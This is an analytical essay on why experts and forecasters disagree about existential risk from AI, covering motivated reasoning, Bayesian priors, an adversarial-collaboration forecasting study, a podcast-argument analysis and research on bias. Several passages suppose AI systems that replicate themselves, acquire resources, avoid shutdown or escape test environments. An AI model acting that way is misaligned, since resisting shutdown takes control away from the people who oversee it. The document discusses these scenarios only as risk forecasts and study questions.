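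Most people have neither shares in an AI company nor a career in AI safety, but loyalty to a political party could give them a motive, as it evidently does on guns and the climate. In the University of Maryland's 2025 poll, majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured all five proposals to regulate AI, so party loyalty can't have been the main influence on opinion about them. That could change if party leaders take opposite sides and their supporters come to see a view of AI as part of who they are.

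### Motivated reasoning on the three tests

People reliably judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with their views. Two well-known claims that extend this finding have not held up. Balanced evidence rarely makes people on opposing sides more extreme when researchers measure their views properly, and skill with numbers doesn't seem to make the bias worse. Researchers also don't know how much of the basic effect comes from what people want to be true and how much from what they already believe.

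Motivated reasoning can lead to either conclusion about AI, since some people would gain from going ahead and others have built their lives around the case for caution. It explains optimism better than pessimism, however, because almost everyone has a reason to want AI to turn out well. It also can't fully explain why two people first disagreed unless their motives came before their opinions. In many cases people probably formed the opinion first, and it led to their jobs, friendships and shareholdings.

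On the third test, the experiments described here dealt with guns, crime, immigration and the climate, and the accusations people exchange about AI are no substitute for experiments on it. A good test would combine Dieckmann's ranges with the randomly assigned funds. Participants would receive a stake in one of the two funds and then read that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 20%. They would say which part of the range was most likely, and a prize for coming closest to the average answer of a panel of forecasters would give them a reason to be accurate.

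If wishes influence how people read uncertainty about AI, the participants who profit from faster development should choose lower figures than the others. The gap should shrink if participants also see a graph of the forecasters' estimates. It should also be smaller among participants who learn which fund they own only after reading the evidence, because they will already have interpreted it. A null result would be harder to interpret, since having $50 at stake only weakly resembles having a career at stake.

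## The rival view: the two sides hold different premises

People who start from different beliefs can disagree about AI without being biased, which is why motivated reasoning is hard to prove in experiments. On the rival view, these beliefs are enough to explain the split, because learning that nobody can predict what AI will do gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

### What ignorance does to a belief

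Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A 20% chance, for example, is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if one is not.

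Suppose the evidence is that experts can't foresee what advanced AI will do. If they would be equally unable to foresee it whether or not AI was going to cause a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% should keep that estimate, and so should someone who put it at 20%. The ratio may be a little above 1, because engineers who understood their systems better would find it easier to make them safe. But a ratio of 1.5 would raise the two estimates only to 0.18% and 27%.

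Stronger evidence doesn't necessarily bring their estimates closer. If both people see evidence that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, the 0.12% estimate rises to about 1.2% and the 20% estimate to about 71%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both people responded correctly to the same evidence. An experimenter who looked only at the gap might think the evidence had polarised them. To raise the lower estimate to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming, and the same evidence would raise the higher estimate to 98%.

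Beliefs this far apart can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose both people score a catastrophe as a loss of 10, going ahead safely as a gain of 1, and waiting as 0. Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 11, or about 9%, should wait. So the person at 0.12% should go ahead and the person at 20% should wait, even though they have the same values and the same evidence.

Another person's opinion is also evidence, which complicates the rival view. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical priors (the beliefs they held before the evidence) can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's estimate, and each knows that the other is rational and knows this too, their estimates must match. So if two people still disagree after a long and honest discussion, they must have had different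 priors, or at least one of them must be reasoning badly or suspect that the other is. Many philosophers and economists doubt that real people share priors. This leaves room for the rival view, but the view then depends on what people's priors are and where they came from.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) debated threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Alexander suggested that many participants had barely come across the arguments for AI risk before,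 and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little.

The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives a full account. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

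The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, either AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved many of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's views.

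The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

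Even this small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a point the skeptics might have raised, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

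Both sides could state each other's arguments fairly well. In a survey at the end, the concerned participants correctly reported that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned participants thought alignment was a hard technical problem and that competition would make companies careless. So ignorance of the arguments was not the main cause of the disagreement, at least among these 22 people.

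The researchers chose people for their opposing views, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general, though they are widely divided. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

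It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to leave people unconvinced. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried one said it had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Slow change and cleverer species

The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that less clever species often die out when a cleverer one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Alexander used a similar comparison in his 2023 reply to Cowen. Neither starting point is obviously unreasonable, and both groups could know the same history.

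The two sides also disagreed about what has to happen for things to go badly. Several skeptics argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and a concerned participant replied that survival would require many things to go right. If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If safety instead requires five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. The second calculation assumes better odds at each step but still gives a much higher chance of catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the argument about survival was the one major argument the skeptics left out when they listed the other side's best points, so they may have understood their opponents less well than the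 survey suggests.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median skeptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant said 88%. But the concerned participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

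Their forecasts also came much closer together over a thousand years. The skeptics' median chance of severe harm from AI in that period was 30%, and the concerned participants' was 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, so the forecasts were closer partly because they covered more kinds of harm, not only because they covered more time. Still, these skeptics evidently did not think AI was harmless. A person can reasonably support going ahead now and dealing with the dangers later if they expect humans to stay in charge until 2450, but not if they expect humans to lose control by 2045.

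However, a low estimate of the risk doesn't always lead someone to favour going ahead. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the median concerned participant. One participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster as they would to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If the possible loss is large enough, people on both sides of the study could want a pause.

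### Which events would change their minds

The participants and researchers looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the risk. They came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants gave quick forecasts on 33 and longer ones on four. The table shows the median answers for five of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the median skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

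| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
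| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| International agreements enforce a pause of at least six months | 3% | 0.09% | 5% | 9% |

The question in the top row, one of the best at reducing the disagreement between the two sides, asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could do all three things. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

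Arithmetic partly explains this. People who are nearly sure of something can't consistently expect to change their minds much, because their present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

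The two groups also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. It would raise the median skeptic's estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10, but leave the median concerned participant's estimate at 25%, a ratio of 1. They may have been picturing different events. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely might imagine a system that technically meets the definition in a test, while someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine one that resists a government trying to turn it off.

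A weakness of the rival view is that it can fit almost any set of answers if each person can have their own prior and their own likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence. Motivated reasoning would also make people weigh the same evidence differently, so a difference in likelihood ratios doesn't favour either explanation.

The numbers are also rough. Participants answered the METR question twice, with very slightly different wording, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of a positive finding was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk after a positive finding was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. With about 11 people on each side, one or two people can change a median a lot.

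The forecasters made all these predictions in the spring of 2023, before they had seen any of the systems built since. The METR question runs until the end of 2030 and requires all three abilities in a system operating "in the wild". An AI that escaped from a test environment but could not support itself outside would not count. A finding that did meet the definition should, by the skeptics' own 2023 figures, make them about ten times as worried as before, but still far less worried than the other side.

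The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether to wait. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9% in a world with an enforced pause and about 22% in one without. The median skeptic put it at 0.09% and 0.10%. The two sides therefore disagreed about both the size of the risk and how much safer a world with a pause would be. But participants mostly treated events like a pause as clues to what kind of world they would be living in, and a world whose governments can agree on a pause is probably safer in other ways. The figures therefore don't measure how much a pause by itself would reduce the risk.

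Each group would change its estimates most if people like themselves changed their minds. If alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't move. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning, so they would take a change in their peers' views as a sign of important news. That is sensible if their peers are good judges. But people who simply wanted to stay in agreement with their group would respond the same way, and the study can't tell which explanation is right.

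### What podcast guests argue about

The disagreement about the speed of AI might have been peculiar to the 22 volunteers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises, and a third model combined the results. Two people then checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196.

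The models classed 87 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, and in 82% of them the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a conflict that would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

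| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the roots. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks no one can keep a superintelligence under control forever, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values seemed to matter more when guests discussed AI companions, where some arguments were about whether a relationship with a machine can be real, but this difference could be due to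 chance.

This is good evidence that the public argument about AI risk is mostly about how the world works, but weaker evidence about why people hold their opinions. Koçak and colleagues say that the reasons people express may not be the ones that led them to their conclusions. Someone building the kind of persuasive case Kunda described would talk about causes and forecasts on a science and technology podcast, whatever their private motives. An engineer with a fortune in shares, for example, would be unlikely to cite the shares as a reason for his view. We would therefore expect this result if the rival view were correct, but also if motivated reasoning were common.

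The podcast data also bear on the idea that worried people put more trust in long arguments. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference is statistically reliable but less than half a premise, and optimists on this podcast also relied on arguments with several steps.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a broad group of experts whether their beliefs about AI go along with what they want done about it, which neither the forecasting project nor the podcast study did. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

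The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

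These beliefs went along with opinions about when to build AI that outdoes the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people who wanted to build it soon rated the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave 3.4 on average. People who wanted it never to be built rated it 1.8. The rival view predicts this, since someone who believes in the off switch has much less reason to wait. But the survey can't show which came first. A person who badly wanted the technology might have come to believe in the off switch for that reason.

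Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of the experts knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It may also partly reflect that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on these arguments and had question-and-answer sessions with specialists, yet their median estimate of the risk rose by just 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity can't explain why those forecasters remained unconvinced, though it may explain why some experts haven't thought about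 the risk.

The survey also included a small experiment in which each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was an ordinary magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase was not statistically significant, and no text clearly raised concern more than the others.

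Field takes this as a sign that the two outlooks are robust. It may be, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference between texts. Less than five minutes of reading is also a weak test, since an expert who already knew Russell's argument would learn nothing from the extract and have no reason to change their mind.

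The survey's low response rate may also have made the two clusters look more distinct than they are among experts in general, if people with strong views were more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

### Where the premises come from

People's premises may themselves come from bias. Someone might assume that the world changes slowly because she favours the status quo, or because the technologies that come to mind most easily, such as cars and computers, didn't end civilisation. Someone else might expect a cleverer species to displace humans because the picture is vivid. If so, the rival view doesn't replace the psychological explanations, which would help explain why the two sides hold different premises.

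Rosenberg and colleagues leave this open. They say the lack of convergence raises the question of how far people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. They also noticed signs of a difference in personality. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences, but no one measured either trait.

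Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued similarly about the concerned participants' trust in reasoning with many steps. One asked whether they trusted such reasoning on every subject or only on AI, since the latter might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects continuity, so the long arguments could result from the position rather than cause it. In a further comment, a reader accepted this but added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake.

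The reply about breaking with the past explains why worried people argue at length, but not why they find the result convincing. The skeptics' method has a similar gap. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. That record gives us good reason to trust their forecasts about next year, but much less reason to trust their sense of how fast the world can change by 2100.

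The two groups' odds at the end of the project differed by a factor of about 208, so biases could explain the whole gap only if each side's odds were wrong by a factor of about 14. If one bias had doubled the concerned participants' odds and another had halved the skeptics', removing both would leave medians of about 11% and 0.24%, which are still far apart. Four separate biases in each group, each changing the odds by a factor of two, would be enough to close the gap, but all four would have to push that group's odds in the same direction.

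A smaller bias could still change what people conclude. With the scores used earlier, a person should wait if the risk is above about 9%. If bias had made the concerned participants' odds four times too high, their estimate without it would be about 6%, and they should favour going ahead. So different premises could explain most of the gap between two people's estimates while bias still determined whether one of them favoured waiting or going ahead.

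It would be unfair to call every starting point a bias, because everyone relies on some premise they can't justify further. A starting point that shifts for irrelevant reasons is better evidence of bias. If a person's estimate rests on evidence about how the world works, it should stay the same when a researcher changes only which policy is presented as the status quo, or first asks the person to spend ten minutes picturing a good future. Any shift would show how much of the estimate came from something else. The best people to test would be those who have already spent weeks defending an estimate, like the 22 in the adversarial collaboration, because they have the least excuse for letting such things change it.

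## Can a bias most people share explain a disagreement?

Most experiments on judgment report the average tendency of everyone who took part, whereas the split over AI is a difference between two groups.

### The same bias in both camps

Suppose 55% of risk-concerned people avoid ambiguity, and so do 55% of risk-skeptical people. Knowing that someone avoids ambiguity then doesn't help you predict which camp she is in. The bias could still affect how many people want a pause. If 70% of the concerned and 30% of the skeptical would want one without the bias, and the bias adds 10 points in each camp, the figures become 80% and 40%. The whole public is more cautious, perhaps mistakenly, but the gap between the camps is still 40 points.

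A shared bias can lead people to opposite conclusions if their beliefs already differ. With the scores used for the rival view, a person should wait if the chance of catastrophe is above about 9%. If one person puts the chance at 1% and another at 6%, both favour going ahead. If both then see a frightening film that doubles the odds they give to catastrophe, their estimates rise to about 2% and 11%, and only the second person now wants to wait. A pollster who asked only for their conclusions would think the film had influenced just one of them.

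People can also share a bias but apply it to different pictures of the options. Let *a* be the share of people who choose the course with the clearer odds when two courses are otherwise evenly matched. Let *c* be the share of the concerned who think pausing has the clearer odds, and *s* the share of the skeptical who think so. The gap in support for a pause is then

(*c* − *s*) × (2*a* − 1).

If *a* is 55%, the gap is only 10 points even when every concerned person thinks pausing has the clearer odds and every skeptical person thinks building does. The gap falls to 4 points if 70% of the concerned and 30% of the skeptical think pausing has the clearer odds. Ellsberg's effect was stronger in the study by Kocher and colleagues, where 61% chose the known bag, but using 61% for *a* would raise the two gaps only to about 22 and 9 points. A bias of this size could decide a close vote, but it wouldn't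 account for much of a deep split. The same formula works for omission bias if *a* is the share of people who prefer not to act, and *c* and *s* are the shares of concerned and skeptical people who see building as the act.

Motivated reasoning also needs only a shared tendency, because an engineer and a campaigner who are equally prone to it want different conclusions.

The remaining possibility is that some people avoid ambiguity more than others. If everyone agrees that building AI is the ambiguous option, but 70% of people concerned about AI and only 40% of skeptics avoid ambiguity, support for a pause could differ by 30 points. This is the most purely psychological explanation, because the two groups could agree about the options and still choose differently. But it works only if a person's dislike of ambiguity is consistent across situations and lasts as long as their opinion of AI.

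### How steady is a person's attitude to ambiguity?

Psychologists can measure attitudes to ambiguity by asking people how tolerant of it they are or by observing their choices. Jach and Smillie (2019) did both in *To fear or fly to the unknown*. As expected, people's self-reported tolerance was linked to traits that involve fear of the unknown (neuroticism) or attraction to it (openness to experience and extraversion). But their choices were unrelated both to these traits and to their self-reported tolerance.

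The choice measures also had poor reliability, meaning that a person's score on them was not very consistent. Unreliable measures hide real relationships. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between dislike of ambiguity and support for an AI pause is 0.2. If the urn bets have a reliability of 0.3 and the opinion question has one of 0.8, a study will tend to find a correlation of only about 0.1. Researchers would then need about 800 people, instead of about 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So Jach and Smillie's null result could mean that self-described tolerance of ambiguity is unrelated to choices, or that the bets were too noisy to show the relationship.

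Schroeder and Gilboa Freedman (2019), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, found a similar divide. People's choices for real money seemed to reflect characteristics rather different from their personality traits. Their own assessments of their economic preferences were more closely related to those traits, especially intolerance of ambiguity.

One reason may be that the two research traditions use "ambiguity" differently. *Reply to decision letter reviews* records that Jach, reviewing Yiu and Feldman's plan, called her own finding "preliminary" and warned against confusing the two meanings. Economists mean unknown probabilities, while psychologists often mean anything "complex, unfamiliar, or insoluble", a phrase she took from a 2009 paper by McLain. Advanced AI arguably fits all three adjectives, so the psychologists' questionnaires may suit it better than experiments with urns do. An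 opinion poll about AI also resembles a questionnaire more than a bet. But if the psychologists' meaning is the relevant one, six decades of urn experiments are mostly evidence about a different kind of uncertainty.

The questionnaire results may also count against this explanation. In Jach and Smillie's study, openness to experience predicted greater tolerance of ambiguity, even after they allowed for intelligence. Some early readers guessed that the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study were more open to experience than the skeptics. If so, the concerned participants should have found AI's unknown odds easier to live with, not harder, as the explanation implies. The guess is untested, so this is only a reason to check before assuming that worried people are less tolerant of uncertainty.

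A single experiment also doesn't show that an attitude lasts. Jach suggested that Yiu and Feldman have each participant choose several times to see how stable the tendency was within a person, but they kept the 1986 study's single choice. Jabarian and Lazarus found that mostly the same people disliked both ambiguous and complicated bets, which suggests some consistency within one experiment. But Cowen and Alexander have disagreed since at least March 2023. To explain an opinion that lasts for years, researchers would have to give the same people similar bets many months apart and find similar answers.

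### What one successful replication is worth

Even a stable bias matters only if the original experiments were sound, which is far from certain in the social sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications usually had a very high chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, and other researchers reviewed the plans in advance.

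Results were statistically significant in the original direction for 151 of the 274 findings (55%). When each paper counted equally, the rate was 49%, both overall and for the 58 psychology papers. Another 24 findings were significant in the opposite direction. Across 13 definitions of success, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

The share of published effects that are real helps in interpreting any single replication. Suppose that half are real, and that a large replication finds a real effect 95% of the time and finds a nonexistent one in the expected direction 2.5% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 38 (0.95 ÷ 0.025), which raises the chance from 50% to about 97%. A failure lowers it to about 5%. But true effects are often smaller than the published ones, so a replication planned around the published size may miss them more than 5% of the time. A failure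 would then lower the chance by less.

A rate of one half may not be right for the biases discussed here either. Most of the classic experiments on them are much older than 2009, and researchers chose to repeat them because they were famous. Still, the recent confirmations of status quo bias and of omission bias in judgments of blame are better results than one would expect for an average finding.

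Tyner and colleagues also found much smaller effects, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original papers. Some decline was inevitable because they chose only positive results to repeat, and chance makes such results more likely to overestimate an effect than to underestimate it. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between people, while one of 0.10 accounts for only 1%. If a bias accounts for 1% of the variation in opinions about AI, knowing who has it would barely help predict who wants a pause.

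Tyner and colleagues warn that a result can replicate even if researchers have misinterpreted it, because the original study and its replication may share a flaw. In research on the affect heuristic, for example, Efendic and colleagues reproduced the pattern in people's ratings but could not show that feelings caused it, and a larger sample can't solve that problem.

### From survey takers to forecasters

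Most of the people in these experiments were students or online survey takers who made a few quick choices. The stakes were often imaginary, and when they were real they were usually a few dollars or euros. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk spent weeks on one subject, knew a good deal about it, and had to defend their views to someone who disagreed. A bias that showed up in the experiments could be weak or absent among these forecasters.

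Harvard employees tended to stick with their existing health plans, which suggests that biases can survive when educated people make important decisions, although loyalty to a trusted doctor may explain some of this. Skill with numbers doesn't clearly protect against bias either. In a study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people who were good with numbers were no less prone to politically motivated reasoning than anyone else.

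In the German survey of opinions about AI, perceived risk and perceived benefit were less strongly linked among researchers than among the public. This could be because the researchers relied less on a single overall feeling about AI, but it could also be because they had more detailed beliefs about which uses are dangerous.

Having to explain their views might also make people less biased, but in Tetlock's experiments it helped only those who knew they would have to before they saw the evidence. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration knew this from the start of the project, but many had already held their views for years and interpreted most of the evidence. Bias could therefore still have caused the original disagreement, even though eight weeks of argument didn't bring the two sides together.

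Forecasters never get feedback on questions about extinction, and the short-term questions on which superforecasters made their name may even have rewarded a habit that suits longer-range ones poorly. Suppose that, on questions that close within a year, things stay the same 90% of the time. A forecaster who gives every change a 10% chance will do well without knowing much about any of them. This is sensible over a year but could be badly wrong over 75 years. (This is a habit of expecting little change, not of preferring it, so it isn't status quo bias.)

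Selection also affects AI safety researchers, who usually enter the field because they find the arguments for danger convincing. Their agreement about the danger is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people chosen for some other reason. Expertise doesn't guarantee freedom from bias in either group. To measure how much bias remains, researchers would have to run the usual experiments on the forecasters themselves.

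### Does a psychological cause discredit a belief?

Suppose researchers found that a forecaster's fear of AI came partly from vivid films. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI is safe, because a person can believe something for a silly reason and still be right. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where the belief in it came from.

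The origin of a belief can still matter to the person who holds it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief, but it is also a reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name, so being told that he believes it "because of the name" should not trouble him.

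Other causes give no such support. If he discovered that he had misheard a conversation about someone else's baby, he should become less sure. Calling an opinion biased means claiming that its real cause doesn't support it. A forecaster might say that she expects a catastrophe because competition will make companies careless, which is a reason to expect one. Her critic replies that she expects it because she watched too many films about robots, which would explain her forecast without supporting it.

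People find it hard to accept such an explanation of their own belief without changing the belief. Jones (2002) argues that a person cannot believe something while committed to certain kinds of explanation of why they believe it. Few people could comfortably say, "AI will turn out well, and I think so only because I own shares in it." Saying the same of someone else is not strange, which may be partly why people use these explanations much more often for the other side's beliefs than for their own.

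How far confidence should fall depends on how much the unreliable cause contributed to the belief. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and learns that the films have doubled her odds. Removing their effect takes her to about 11%, still far above the skeptics' 0.12%. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the films influenced her at all, she should settle on about 15.5%, halfway between 11% and 20%. With the scores used earlier, she should favour waiting at any probability above 9%, so neither correction changes her conclusion. If she had started at 12%, halving her odds would take her to about 6%, and her conclusion would change.

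This calculation assumes that she knows which part of her belief is biased. But she might discover that films influenced her without knowing how much, or in which of her judgments. She would then do better to write down the evidence again, perhaps with someone who disagrees, than to subtract a guessed amount for the bias.

### Seeing bias in other people

Both sides could correct themselves in this way if they recognised their own biases, but people are much better at noticing other people's. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people said they were less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travellers at an airport, depending on the survey. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their self-assessments were accurate.

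In the final study by Pronin and colleagues, participants judged a peer's self-flattering explanation of test results to be biased but considered their own, equally flattering explanation unbiased.

The seminar comparison is the most informative. A person who claims to be less biased than average may be right, and most people could be right to claim this if a few were extremely biased. But if everyone in a class judged accurately, their average self-rating would equal their average rating of the class. If the average self-rating is lower, some of them must be wrong.

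Chandrashekar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the original studies in preregistered experiments with 969 people and again found that people saw themselves as less biased than others. The original samples had only 24 to 91 people. Most of the new participants were Americans recruited online, who compared themselves with the average American. They may not have been typical, so part of the difference they reported could be accurate. A group of 45 students in Hong Kong mostly avoids this problem, because they compared themselves with the average student at their own university, but the group is small.

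The participants rated eight biases, including self-interest and judging new information by whether it fits one's existing beliefs. People arguing about AI make similar accusations. The list did not include ambiguity aversion, omission bias or status quo bias, so the experiments don't show that people are equally blind to those. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments suggest that they may be, because students in them doubted that they had shown status quo bias.

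Professional training doesn't remove the blind spot. In 2003, Jason Dana and George Loewenstein reported that doctors thought gifts from drug companies had no effect on their own judgment but a strong effect on their colleagues'. An AI researcher with valuable shares could easily think the same about the effect of owning shares.

Pronin (2007) gives two main reasons for the blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias and trust what they find, although bias mostly operates without their noticing. They also believe they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. In the argument about AI, each side would then treat the other's disagreement as proof that the other is biased.

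### When both sides can make the same charge

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls rejecting what people say by attributing a bias to them "debunking", and asks how often it can help someone rationally keep a belief that others dispute. It can help only if you have reason to think the other people are more biased than you are. If you think there is a 40% chance that bias produced your opponent's view, and you have no independent reason to put the chance lower for your own, then the possibility of bias gives you as much reason to doubt your view as hers.

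Evidence that a bias affects one side more than the other has to be independent of their disagreement. Cowen thinks worried people overestimate the danger because disasters are easy to describe, while Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate it because they can't remember such a disaster. Neither can use the difference between the other side's estimate and his own as evidence, because that assumes his own is right. Better evidence would be an experiment in which changing a detail irrelevant to the danger shifted one side's estimates but not the other's. No one has published such a comparison for these two camps.

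Correcting for the bias should make each side somewhat less confident, but that doesn't mean they should meet in the middle. Each should return to the estimate it would have reached without the bias, and nobody knows what those estimates are. If the two sides completely debunked each other, they would have no idea how dangerous AI is, just as when the argument began.

An author's bias matters more to readers who can't judge the argument themselves. They have to rely on the author's word, so they need to know whether the author would have made the same claim if it were false. A reader who can follow a technical argument that AI is dangerous should mainly ask whether it is correct, and treat the author's motives as a reason to check it more carefully.

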